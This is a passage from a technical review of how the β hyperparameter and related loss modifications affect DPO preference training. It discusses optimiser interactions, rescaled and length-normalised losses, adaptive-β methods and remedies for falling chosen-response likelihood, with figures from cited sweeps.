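| 100,000 | 218 | 69 | 20 |

The widest gap comes from the largest β in a short run, an intermediate β in a run of medium length, and the smallest β in a long run. The numbers illustrate this pattern for an isolated pair and are not predictions of the gap in a real run.

### When a larger beta weakens the update

The update weight is β(1 − σ(βΔ)), so increasing β has two opposing effects on a pair with a positive margin Δ. It raises the first factor, β, and shrinks the second, 1 − σ(βΔ), by bringing σ(βΔ) closer to 1. Ren and Sutherland remark that a larger β makes the model update less on such pairs, but their reasoning accounts only for the second factor.

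At a fixed positive Δ, the derivative of the weight with respect to β is

σ(−βΔ) · [1 − βΔ · σ(βΔ)].

DPO weights each pair's gradient by β · σ(−βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probability ratios against the reference model, and βΔ is the reward margin. For a fixed positive Δ, the derivative of this weight with respect to β is positive as long as βΔ · σ(βΔ) is below 1, which holds until βΔ reaches about 1.28. A larger β therefore strengthens the update when the reward margin is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that. For a pair with a gap of 10, the weight is 0.019 at β = 0.05, peaks at 0.028 near β = 0.128, and drops to 0.024 at β = 0.2 and 0.0033 at β = 0.5.

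The turning point moves during training. At a gap of 2, it is at β = 0.64, which is higher than the values most people use, so a larger β strengthens nearly every early update. At a gap of 50, it is at β = 0.026, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would weaken the update. For pairs with a negative gap, a larger β always strengthens the update, as Ren and Sutherland say.

This explains why papers describe the effect of beta in opposite terms. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones keep the model closer to the reference. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) and *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) call low values aggressive and high values conservative. The first paper is describing the force of an update at a small margin, while the other two are describing how far the model can eventually move. Both descriptions can be true of the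 same run at different stages.

The terms used to describe a failing run can lead to the wrong adjustment of β. Lowering β may help if the run has become unstable in its first few steps, but it will probably make the drift worse if the log-probabilities have drifted by hundreds after several epochs.

### How the optimiser changes beta's effect

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses gradients at their actual size, so β acts as a multiplier on the learning rate. Kruzhilov measured this with Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Across a twentyfold range of β, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

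Kruzhilov then trained at 14 values of β, for six epochs each, with the same learning rate. The table gives results for six of these values, measured on held-out pairs at each run's best epoch.

| β | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap Δ | 16 | 28 | 152 | 75 | 29 | 12 |
| Average reward margin βΔ | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

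The model diverged furthest from its reference at an intermediate β, while the reward margin rose with β across the whole range. The run with the largest margin in the table moved least from its reference. Reward margins from runs with different values of β are therefore weak evidence of which model has changed more.

To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once its update weight falls below some tolerance τ. The gap at that point is

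Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the weight starts below the tolerance and the model hardly moves. The gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ, where the reward margin is again 1.28. The observed peak was at a β between 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006.

The formula fits the shape of the curve well, but only after Kruzhilov scaled its height down to about a third. The formula also describes a single ideal pair, and τ depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. A developer can expect a peak in an SGD sweep but has no reason to expect it at 0.0025.

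Adam's rescaling weakens the multiplying role. If β multiplies every gradient, it also multiplies the running estimate by which Adam divides each step, and the two cancel. Kruzhilov writes the step as

−η · a / (√b + ε/β),

where η is the learning rate, a and b are the running averages of the gradient and of its square with β taken out, and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. The factor β survives only in the last term. Kruzhilov estimates that this term halves the first steps at a β of about 0.00001 in one model and 0.0000007 in another. At ordinary values, between 0.01 and 0.2, the cancellation is almost complete.

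Under Adam, the remaining effect of β is on how soon pairs saturate. Runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 start with steps of about the same size, but pairs keep contributing to the gradient for longer at β = 0.01, so that run tends to move the model further. "Small beta is aggressive" is therefore the better rule of thumb for Adam and similar optimisers.

The cancellation requires β to multiply the whole gradient. If the loss also contains an SFT term with a fixed weight, lowering β weakens the preference term relative to the SFT term, and Adam does not undo that change.

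### Kruzhilov's rescaled loss

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* proposes to remove the multiplier from the loss itself. The new loss subtracts log 2 from the DPO loss and divides the result by β:

L′ = (1/β) · log[(1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2].

Dividing the DPO loss by β leaves its minimum in the same place and makes its derivative with respect to Δ equal to −σ(−βΔ). Since Δ is zero at the start of training, every run starts with an update weight of 1/2, and β controls only how quickly that weight shrinks as Δ grows. As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss approaches −Δ/2 plus a constant, and the weight stays at 1/2 however large Δ becomes. Runs at that limit were less stable.

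With SGD, rescaling the loss is equivalent to adjusting the learning rate. A standard run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001 should match a rescaled run with a learning rate of 0.00001, and in Kruzhilov's experiments the two followed nearly the same course. Eight paired runs showed no significant difference in benchmark scores. The rescaled loss is easier to tune, but it doesn't change the balance between the chosen and rejected gradients, so it does not remove the cause of the fall in probability of both chosen and rejected responses.

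It is also useful for monitoring, because ordinary DPO losses are not comparable across values of β. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01 and with β = 0.02, halving the learning rate in the second run. From the first epoch on, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005. But the first model had diverged about three times as far from the reference model, and the two models' win rates differed by about 14 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the divergence differed by a factor of ten.

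An auditor can apply the same conversion to existing logs. A loss of 0.220 becomes −4.7 at β = 0.1 and −47 at β = 0.01, which shows the difference in the underlying gaps.

### Length normalisation

Some variants of DPO divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. This makes the gap much smaller, so β has to be larger to produce the same margin. For two responses of 100 tokens, a total gap of 14 becomes 0.14 per token. A β of 0.1 on the total gap and a β of 10 on the per-token gap both give a margin of 1.4.

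The best-known variant of this kind is SimPO, which also drops the reference model and subtracts a target margin γ. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO, using β = 2 on pairs of similar quality and β = 10 on pairs with a large difference. Both values are much higher than DPO's usual 0.1, but for 200-token responses they are equivalent to 0.01 and 0.05 on total log-probabilities, which are below it.

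Length normalisation divides β by the number of tokens in the response, so the equivalent β without normalisation depends on length. For a 400-token response, a β of 10 corresponds to 0.025. When the two responses differ in length, the loss also gives more weight to the gradient of the shorter one. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the chosen gradient gets four times the weight. Length normalisation can therefore change whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely, which changing β alone cannot do in a single step on one pair.

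### Published sweeps

Wu and colleagues tested whether the best β depends on the data. They trained Pythia models of 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters for one epoch on Anthropic-HH. The "low gap" set used the original pairs, whose two responses are often close in quality. For the "high gap" set, they kept the chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones with text from a Pythia 2.8B model after SFT. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. Fan and colleagues reprint the resulting win rates:

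| Type of pair | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| High gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

The preferred direction for beta clearly reverses between the two types of pair. But the best value was at the edge of the tested range for both, so the sweep does not locate an optimum for either.

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at β = 0.1 on high-gap pairs to overfitting. Fan and colleagues add that a larger β reduces the influence of pairs the model already separates well and increases that of pairs it ranks incorrectly. The high-gap set changed the source of the rejected responses as well as their quality, so the model may instead have learned to separate these pairs by avoiding typical model-written text. A low β would let it move very far in that direction. Separate log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses would help test this explanation.

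Much smaller values did better in a more recent sweep. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models on creative writing with online DPO. A smaller language model judged the training pairs, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, gave the results Elo ratings, which summarise many pairwise comparisons. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122, although 0.02 slightly outperformed 0.01. Over the same range, a smoothed measure of KL divergence at the peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89.

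These results are compatible with the high-gap sweep. Online DPO draws both responses from the current model, so they tend to be similar in style and quality. Fresh pairs also limit the harm from drifting far from the reference. The sweep's ratings extend only to step 260, and longer runs at β = 0.002 could look worse.

A checkpoint can also be rated highly even though its outputs have lost variety, so ratings alone are a poor basis for choosing β. In another of Raychev and colleagues' runs, which was not part of the β sweep, 94% of the outputs from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line.

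Few published sweeps test whether a larger β limits the fall in the chosen response's log-probability. Wu and colleagues mainly report win rates, Raychev and colleagues report ratings and KL values, and Kruzhilov's long sweep gives gaps and KL values. None of these results separates the chosen response's log-probability from the rejected one's across values of β. Pollanen's sweep, which found opposite correlations between margin and logic score in two models, does not settle the question either. The expectation that a larger β limits the fall therefore rests mostly on the loss formula, with indirect support from the smaller gaps in Kruzhilov's SGD runs above β = 0.003.

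### Changing beta for each batch or pair

If different pairs need different values, a training program could adjust β as it goes. The method of Wu and colleagues sets a new value for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (M − M₀)].

β-DPO sets β for each batch to β₀[1 + α(M − M₀)], where β₀ is a base value (usually 0.1), M is the batch's average reward margin calculated with β₀, M₀ is a running average over past batches, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 and β₀ = 0.1, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly pairs whose margins are far from the average.

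Adjusting β and filtering together raised the win rate on Anthropic-HH from 26.2% to 30.2% for the smallest Pythia model and from 51.5% to 57.1% for the largest. For the smallest model, adjusting β alone raised the win rate to only 27.2%, while filtering alone raised it to 29.0%. Adjusting β alone helped the largest model more, raising its win rate to 55.2%.

Wu and colleagues also applied the formula to each pair separately, which usually made results worse. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, ordinary DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, per-batch β won 34.9% and per-pair β won 16.8%. Per-pair adjustment also widened the spread of margins, which they take as a sign that it amplifies the effect of outliers.

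Rho criticises the per-batch method because it applies one β to every pair in a batch, and because the formula can make β negative. With α = 0.6, this happens when a batch's average margin is more than 1.67 below the running average. A negative β reverses the update, so training would lower the probability of the chosen responses and raise that of the rejected ones. Setting a positive minimum for β prevents this.

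Margin Adaptive DPO, Rho's alternative, leaves β fixed and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight. A separate reward model first estimates how strongly people would prefer the chosen response. Pairs with a small estimated difference get more weight and pairs with a large one get less. If h is the estimated difference, the weight for a correctly ranked pair is

σ(c · h) / σ(h),

where c is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 2, so the adjustment is fairly mild. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, Rho reports an advantage over β-DPO of about 5% at standard sampling temperatures and 11.3% when sampling was more random.

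Weighting a pair's loss has a different effect from changing its β. Tripling the loss triples the pair's update weight at every Δ. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 also triples the update weight at Δ = 0, but roughly halves it at Δ = 10 and almost eliminates it at Δ = 50. He et al. prove that no set of fixed weights can reproduce the gradients of a per-pair β throughout training.

SP²DPO, proposed by He and colleagues, sets β for each pair of responses before training. Three language models rate how much the two responses differ and how confident they are in that judgement. The product of the two ratings, which lies between 0 and 1, determines a β between 0.03 and 0.3. This is meant to make clear errors, such as unsafe or false answers, shape the model more than differences of style.

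Both SP²DPO and β-DPO tend to give clear-cut pairs a higher β, but for opposite reasons. With SP²DPO, He and colleagues want those pairs to have more influence, while Wu and colleagues designed β-DPO to make the model learn from them more cautiously. A higher β gives the pairs more influence early in training but makes the model learn from them more cautiously later. A developer who wants safety pairs to keep their influence until the end would do better to increase their loss weight.

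The results for SP²DPO are modest. He et al. trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, using win rates adjusted for answer length. The DPO baseline used the best beta out of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for each model.

| Model | Best single β | Random β per pair | Combined ratings | Best set of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45% | 6.02% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
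| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08% | 39.35% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57% | – | – | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80% | 32.02% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The combined ratings, which are the method's default, scored slightly below the best single β on all three models tested. The settings in the last column beat the best single β on two of four, but He and colleagues picked those settings by their scores on the same benchmark. The ratings carry useful information, since they did better than random values, and they avoid a separate sweep for each model, but they are not a clear improvement on trying three values of β.

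ξ-DPO removes β altogether, though from SimPO's loss and not from DPO's. Let a_w and a_l be the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. The method replaces their difference with the ratio

(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|.

This ratio always lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying both values by β would not change it. For example, it is 0.2 when a_w = −1 and a_l = −1.5. Training moves each pair's ratio towards a target ξ and almost stops for that pair once its ratio has passed ξ. Fan and colleagues set ξ at a percentile of the ratios under the starting model, using the 95th for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. Across four set-ups, their method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 1.9 to 3.3 points higher than SimPO's.

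A developer must still choose ξ, which now determines when a pair stops contributing, and must decide which kind of data they have. Fan and colleagues show a run in which the chosen reward rose and the rejected one fell. However, the method treats the denominator as a constant when it calculates gradients, so each pair still combines an upward push on the chosen response with a downward push on the rejected one. The loss therefore does not guarantee that the chosen reward will rise.

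### A procedure for choosing a value

No published result supports a universal value of β. The procedure below is based on the loss formula and the evidence above, and it assumes the developer has enough compute for a few short training runs.

1. Check whether the loss uses total or per-token log-probabilities. To carry a β over from the first form to the second, multiply it by the typical response length.

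2. Work out the gap that each candidate value implies. If about 90% of annotators would agree with a typical label, the target margin is 2.2, which means a Δ of 22 at β = 0.1 and 220 at β = 0.01. For responses of 100 tokens, the second figure is a relative change of 2.2 per token, which is a reason for caution with off-policy data.

3. Start with 0.1 and add values about three times smaller and larger. If the best result is at the edge of the range, extend it. Smaller values are more promising for on-policy or closely matched pairs, and larger ones for pairs with an obvious difference in quality.

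4. With Adam, keep the learning rate the same across the first runs. With SGD, multiply the learning rate by 0.1/β, so that every run starts with updates of the same size as at β = 0.1. Otherwise the sweep mixes the effect of saturation with that of training speed.

5. In every run, record the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, along with the distribution of Δ. Estimate the KL divergence on fresh samples from the trained model, since the training pairs cannot reveal a shift towards other answers.

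6. Compare the runs by task performance on held-out prompts, never by DPO loss or reward margin. To compare how well they separate held-out pairs, calculate −log σ of the current log-probability difference without multiplying it by β, as Kruzhilov does.

7. Compare checkpoints with the same average Δ as well as the final models. If the chosen response has fallen by a similar amount at that gap in every run, β is only controlling how far training goes, and stopping earlier may work just as well.

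8. Among the values whose task performance is within the variation between random seeds, choose the one with the smallest KL divergence. This will often be the largest β, but the SGD sweep shows that it need not be.

If the probability of the chosen response falls sharply at every β that gives acceptable performance, tuning β further is unlikely to help. The overlap between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses is then a more likely cause than the scale of the loss, and the developer needs to change the preference pairs, the starting model or the loss itself.

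## Changing the starting model, the pairs or the loss to limit the fall

A developer can limit the fall by making changes before DPO begins, by changing the loss, or by changing how the optimiser turns gradients into an update. Changes made before DPO mainly affect how unlikely the rejected responses are and how strongly the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses overlap. Most of the new losses either put more weight on raising the chosen response's probability relative to lowering the rejected one's, or make the downward pressure on the rejected response fade earlier.

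### Before DPO begins

Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing effect by running SFT on both responses in each pair before DPO, which made the rejected responses more likely when DPO started. This should also make the rejected response's gradient smaller.

Two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B went through different SFT before the same DPO training. One received two epochs on the chosen responses, and the other received two epochs on both the chosen and the rejected responses. The table shows how often ChatGPT and Claude 3 preferred the answers of the copy trained on both.

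| Epochs of DPO | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| Claude 3 | 47% | 52% | 60% | 54% |

Before DPO, the copy trained on both responses was slightly worse than the baseline, as expected after SFT on rejected responses. It became better during DPO, and its advantage was largest at four epochs. Both copies had the same number of DPO epochs in each comparison, so part of the advantage may come from the baseline having already passed its best checkpoint.

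The method suits data in which the rejected response is reasonable but worse than the chosen one. If the rejected responses are unsafe or false, SFT teaches the model to produce them, and DPO then has to undo that training.

Ren and Sutherland saw log-probabilities fall faster during DPO after a longer SFT stage, so a developer whose chosen responses lose probability early in DPO could restart it from an earlier SFT checkpoint. This requires no further SFT, but the earlier checkpoint may not yet have learned the format or the task.

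On-policy pairs address the same problem through the data. The model has just sampled both responses, so neither is likely to be in the far tail of its distribution. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is why on-policy training often works better. The benefit fades as training makes the rejected responses less likely, so the developer has to keep sampling new pairs and paying to have them judged.

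On-policy sampling does not remove the other cause of the fall, the overlap between the two answers' gradients. Two answers from the same model often share wording and structure, which increases this overlap. Luo and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT for safety on on-policy pairs. Ordinary DPO should have raised the model's refusal rate on held-out harmful requests, but it lowered the rate slightly, from 72.3% to 70.8%.

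A developer can also train on fewer pairs, filtered by CHES score or by reward margin. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) took a Llama-3-8B model that had already been through preference training, calculated its reward margin for every pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They then trained a different model, Tulu 3 8B after SFT, on these pairs. The table gives the trained model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

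| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with smallest margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The selected pairs did at least as well as the full dataset, to within rounding, and always beat a random tenth of the data. On Skywork, even the random tenth beat the full dataset, so some of the gain there came from training less.

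Qi and colleagues justify the method by the update weight, which is larger for pairs with small margins. But that weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, and they measured margins under a different model. Under the model being trained, every pair starts with a margin of zero. They also rank pairs by the signed margin, so the selection starts with pairs where the other model ranks the rejected response above the preferred one, and some of those pairs may be mislabelled.

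The method could even make the fall in likelihoods worse. Pairs whose two responses have similar gradients separate slowly, so a small margin after training may indicate the overlap that lowers the chosen response's likelihood. The study reports win rates and reward-model accuracy, which don't show whether this happens. A developer who tries the method should therefore log the log-probabilities of the chosen responses.

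### Rebalancing the pull and the push

DPO gives the gradients of the two responses equal weight. Yuan and colleagues extend their gradient condition to losses that do not. If the weight on the chosen gradient is k times the weight on the rejected one, then

chosen response rises if k · ‖g_w‖² > ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

rejected response falls if k · ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ < ‖g_l‖².

The table shows the effect of one small step for several values of k in the earlier example where both responses fall. The squared gradient lengths are 4 and 9, the inner product is 5, and the weight on the rejected gradient is held at 1.

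| k | 1 (DPO) | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen | −1 | +1 | +3 | +15 |
| Change in rejected | −4 | −1.5 | +1 | +16 |
| Change in Δ | +3 | +2.5 | +2 | −1 |

The two responses move in opposite directions only if k is between 1.25 and 1.8. Below that range both fall, and above it both rise. Once k exceeds 4, the gap between them shrinks. Each pair has its own range, so a single value of k for a whole dataset will be too weak for some pairs and too strong for others.

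### Anchoring the chosen response

In the formulas below, δ_w is the change in the chosen response's log-probability relative to the reference model and δ_l is the same change for the rejected response, so Δ = δ_w − δ_l.

The simplest anchor adds an SFT term to the loss:

L = −log σ(βΔ) − λ · log π_θ(y_w|x).

The pull on the chosen response now has a weight of βσ(−m) + λ, while the push on the rejected one still has a weight of βσ(−m). Their ratio k therefore increases with the reward margin. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, k is 1.2 at m = 0, 1.4 at m = 1, 1.8 at m = 2 and 6.6 at m = 4. If the gradients in the example stayed the same, the log-probabilities of both responses would fall at first. Then the chosen response's would rise while the rejected one's kept falling, then both would rise, and eventually the gap between them would stop growing. Because k increases during training as the margin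 grows, an anchor that looks too weak in the first hundred steps may be too strong later.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, applies the anchor only when it is needed. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, its loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ − λ · max(0, −δ_w)).

The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Once the response becomes less likely than that, k rises to (β + λ)/β. At β = 0.1, any λ between 0.025 and 0.08 would separate the pair in the example.

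Because the penalty is inside the logistic function, it can still lose almost all its effect when the rejected response becomes very unlikely. Suppose λ is 0.05, and the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 10 and that of the rejected response by 100. The reward margin is 9 and the penalty is 0.5, so the factor σ(−8.5) shrinks the whole update to almost nothing, and the log-probability of the chosen response barely changes.

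Cal-DPO gives each response its own target. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* writes it, the loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ) + (δ_w − c)² + (δ_l + c)², with c = 1/(2β).

At β = 0.1, the targets are a rise of 5 for the chosen response and a fall of 5 for the rejected one. The squared terms dominate, giving each response's gradient a weight of 10 at the start of training, compared with 0.05 from the preference term. If both responses fall by 5, the rejected one has reached its target and its squared term no longer contributes a gradient, while the gradient from the chosen one's squared term has doubled. Few other losses specify the outcome so fully, but the targets are arbitrary, since nothing in the preference data implies that a good answer should become about 150 times more likely.

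Yuan and colleagues included several anchored losses in their TL;DR runs. The log-probability of the chosen summaries rose with DPO-Positive and with three losses that add an SFT term (CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF). With SPPO, which like Cal-DPO has a separate target for each response, the chosen summaries became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The anchors had the intended effect on likelihoods in these runs, but the runs do not show whether the summaries improved.

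### Capping the gap

IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

L = (Δ − 1/(2β))².

IPO sets a target for the gap of 5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.01. Once a pair passes its target, the gradient reverses and narrows the gap. The pull on the chosen response and the push on the rejected one always have equal weight, so IPO can only stop the chosen response from moving, not change the direction in which it moves at any given step.

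The cap depends on how the software measures log-probability. Yuan and colleagues point out that TRL, a widely used training library, divides each log-probability by the length of the response when it calculates the IPO loss. The target then applies to the gap per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a target of 5 per token means a total gap of 500, which is too large to limit the gap much. This may be why the chosen summaries still became less likely under IPO in their runs.

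### Weakening the push on the rejected response

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's change by a coefficient f, usually below 1:

L = −log σ(β[δ_w − f · δ_l]).

The coefficient is the same for every pair, though it can follow a schedule during training. It makes k equal to 1/f, so the pair in the example would need an f between 0.56 and 0.8. At f = 0.95, k is only 1.05, and the chosen response's probability would still fall.

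Bounded-DPO, the remedy from *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. The mixture never falls below (1 − λ)π_ref, however unlikely the response becomes. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, suppressing the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to the reward margin. After that, the loss can fall much further only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

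Gate-DPO, the method proposed in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, sets the coefficient separately for each pair and updates it throughout training. The loss is

L = −log σ(β[δ_w − g · δ_l]), with g = σ(α(s − τ)).

In the sequence-level version, s is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response, τ is 0.10 and α is 50. The gate g is 0.99 when s is 0.20, 0.5 when s is 0.10 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. Training treats g as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the model cannot reduce the loss by changing the gate.

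A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to lower the gate. It still applies one value of g to the whole response. With its default τ of 0.005, g never falls below 0.44.

The gate also keeps the pull on the chosen response strong for longer. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 2 and that of the rejected one by 30, with β = 0.1. In DPO, the reward margin is 2.8 and both gradients have a weight of 0.006. With g = 0.1, the quantity inside the logistic function is only 0.1. The pull then has a weight of 0.048, eight times its weight in DPO, while the push has a weight of 0.005, almost the same as before. When the gate is nearly closed, the loss is close to −log σ(βδ_w), and training becomes a form of SFT on the chosen response.

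Unlike Bounded-DPO, Gate-DPO adjusts to the rejected response's current probability. It can therefore weaken the push on an off-policy response that was extremely unlikely from the start, even before the reward margin has grown.

Another reason to weaken the push is that the rejected response may be good. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of two responses with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO treats the second response as simply wrong. Lan's method, MaPPO, reweights the rejected response using prior estimates of both rewards. Lan reports consistent improvements on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. MaPPO adds no new coefficient to tune, but its results depend on the quality of the reward estimates.

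### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the objective from which DPO is derived. They replace the KL penalty with a general f-divergence, which is the average of f(π_θ/π_ref) over responses from the reference model. Let t_w and t_l be the ratios π_θ/π_ref for the chosen and rejected responses. The loss becomes

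L = −log σ(βf′(t_w) − βf′(t_l)),

where f′ is the derivative of f. The KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t, whose derivative is log t + 1. The ones cancel and the result is the DPO loss.

They explain the fall by showing that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the model can move probability to any other response without penalty. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the optimal model gives every response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability, where c is the value of t that minimises f. For the KL divergence, c is 1/e, or about 0.37, so the log-probability of both responses in each pair falls by at least 1.

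To avoid this, Pipano and colleagues require f to have its minimum at 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent the fall, but not that it is sufficient. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which gives

L = −log σ(β[δ_w · e^(−δ_w) − δ_l · e^(−δ_l)]).

They describe this as DPO with a β that increases for any response that has become less likely. The next table applies the formula to a rejected response at β = 0.01 while the chosen response stays at its reference level.

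| Fall in rejected log-probability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push in DPO, relative to the start | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Push in SquaredPO, relative to the start | 1 | 21 | 55 | 1.1 | 0.005 |

The push first becomes much stronger, then almost disappears once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 5.5. SquaredPO therefore stops the suppression early, whereas DPO at the same β would continue it for hundreds of units. SquaredPO also limits increases. The function (log t)/t is largest at t = e, so raising the chosen response's log-probability by more than 1 increases the loss. For the same reason, if a rejected response's log-probability has risen by more than 1, the loss pushes it further up.

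Pipano and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with β = 0.01. The chosen responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's summaries with those of the original model.

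| Win rate over the original model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SquaredPO | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO clearly protected the model from the harm of long training. But its win rate of 51% means the summaries were hardly better than before training, and DPO's best checkpoint was at least as good. The two methods also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench after one epoch. For a developer who can stop DPO after one epoch, these results give little reason to switch. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so it may do better with tuning.

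### Changing the update

The remaining remedies keep the preference data and change how training uses the gradients. Yuan and colleagues propose to divide each response's gradient by its own length:

parameter change ∝ g_w/‖g_w‖ − g_l/‖g_l‖.

This sets k to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which always lies inside the range that separates the two responses unless their gradients point in exactly the same direction. In the example, k is 1.5. The chosen response rises by an amount proportional to ‖g_w‖ · (1 − cosine similarity), so pairs whose gradients overlap heavily raise it only slightly, but they no longer lower it.

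Like the gradient condition, this guarantee covers only a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. The method also needs the length of each response's gradient, but ordinary training calculates only a weighted sum of the gradients over a batch. Calculating each length would make every step considerably slower.

Their second proposal is to restrict the loss to the tokens that matter. In their sentiment pairs, these would ideally be only "positive" and "negative". A learned score for each token determines whether it is included, and a penalty on the number of included tokens keeps the selection small. This removes the shared tokens that cause most of the gradient overlap.

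Yuan and colleagues propose both methods but do not report tests of them. With learned scores, training may select the tokens that widen the gap most easily, which are not necessarily the ones that make an answer better. For pairs built from small corrections, a developer could get a similar mask by comparing the two texts directly.

Luo and colleagues modify the optimiser instead. They analyse how the residual changes during training in a model with fixed features. The curvature of the loss with respect to the logits can be split into independent directions, each with a curvature value κ. When training pushes a token down, one small step multiplies the residual's component in each direction by about

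1 + sκ,

where s is the effective step size. Components in steep directions therefore grow fastest, which is how Luo and colleagues explain squeezing.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) calculates the gradient at a point slightly shifted from the current parameters. With the right sign for the shift, the growth factor per step becomes 1 + s(κ − qκ²), where q grows with the size of the shift. SAM therefore slows growth most in the steepest directions. With s = 0.5 and q = 1, growth per step falls from 20% to 12% in a direction with κ = 0.4, but only from 2.5% to 2.4% in a direction with κ = 0.05.

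Ordinary SAM needs a second pass through the whole model, which nearly doubles the training time. The version that Luo and colleagues recommend, logits-SAM, shifts only the output matrix:

1. Calculate the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the output matrix.
2. Move the matrix a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Calculate the gradient of all parameters with the shifted matrix.
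4. Restore the matrix and apply the update.

This added only 2–3% to the training time for Pythia 2.8B. The table compares DPO with and without it. The first three rows use Pythia 2.8B and the last two use Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH, win rate over the SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Anthropic-HH, win rate over the chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
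| TL;DR, win rate over the SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 19.0% | 23.1% |

In the on-policy safety test, where DPO had lowered the refusal rate on held-out requests, logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%, above the original model's 72.3%.

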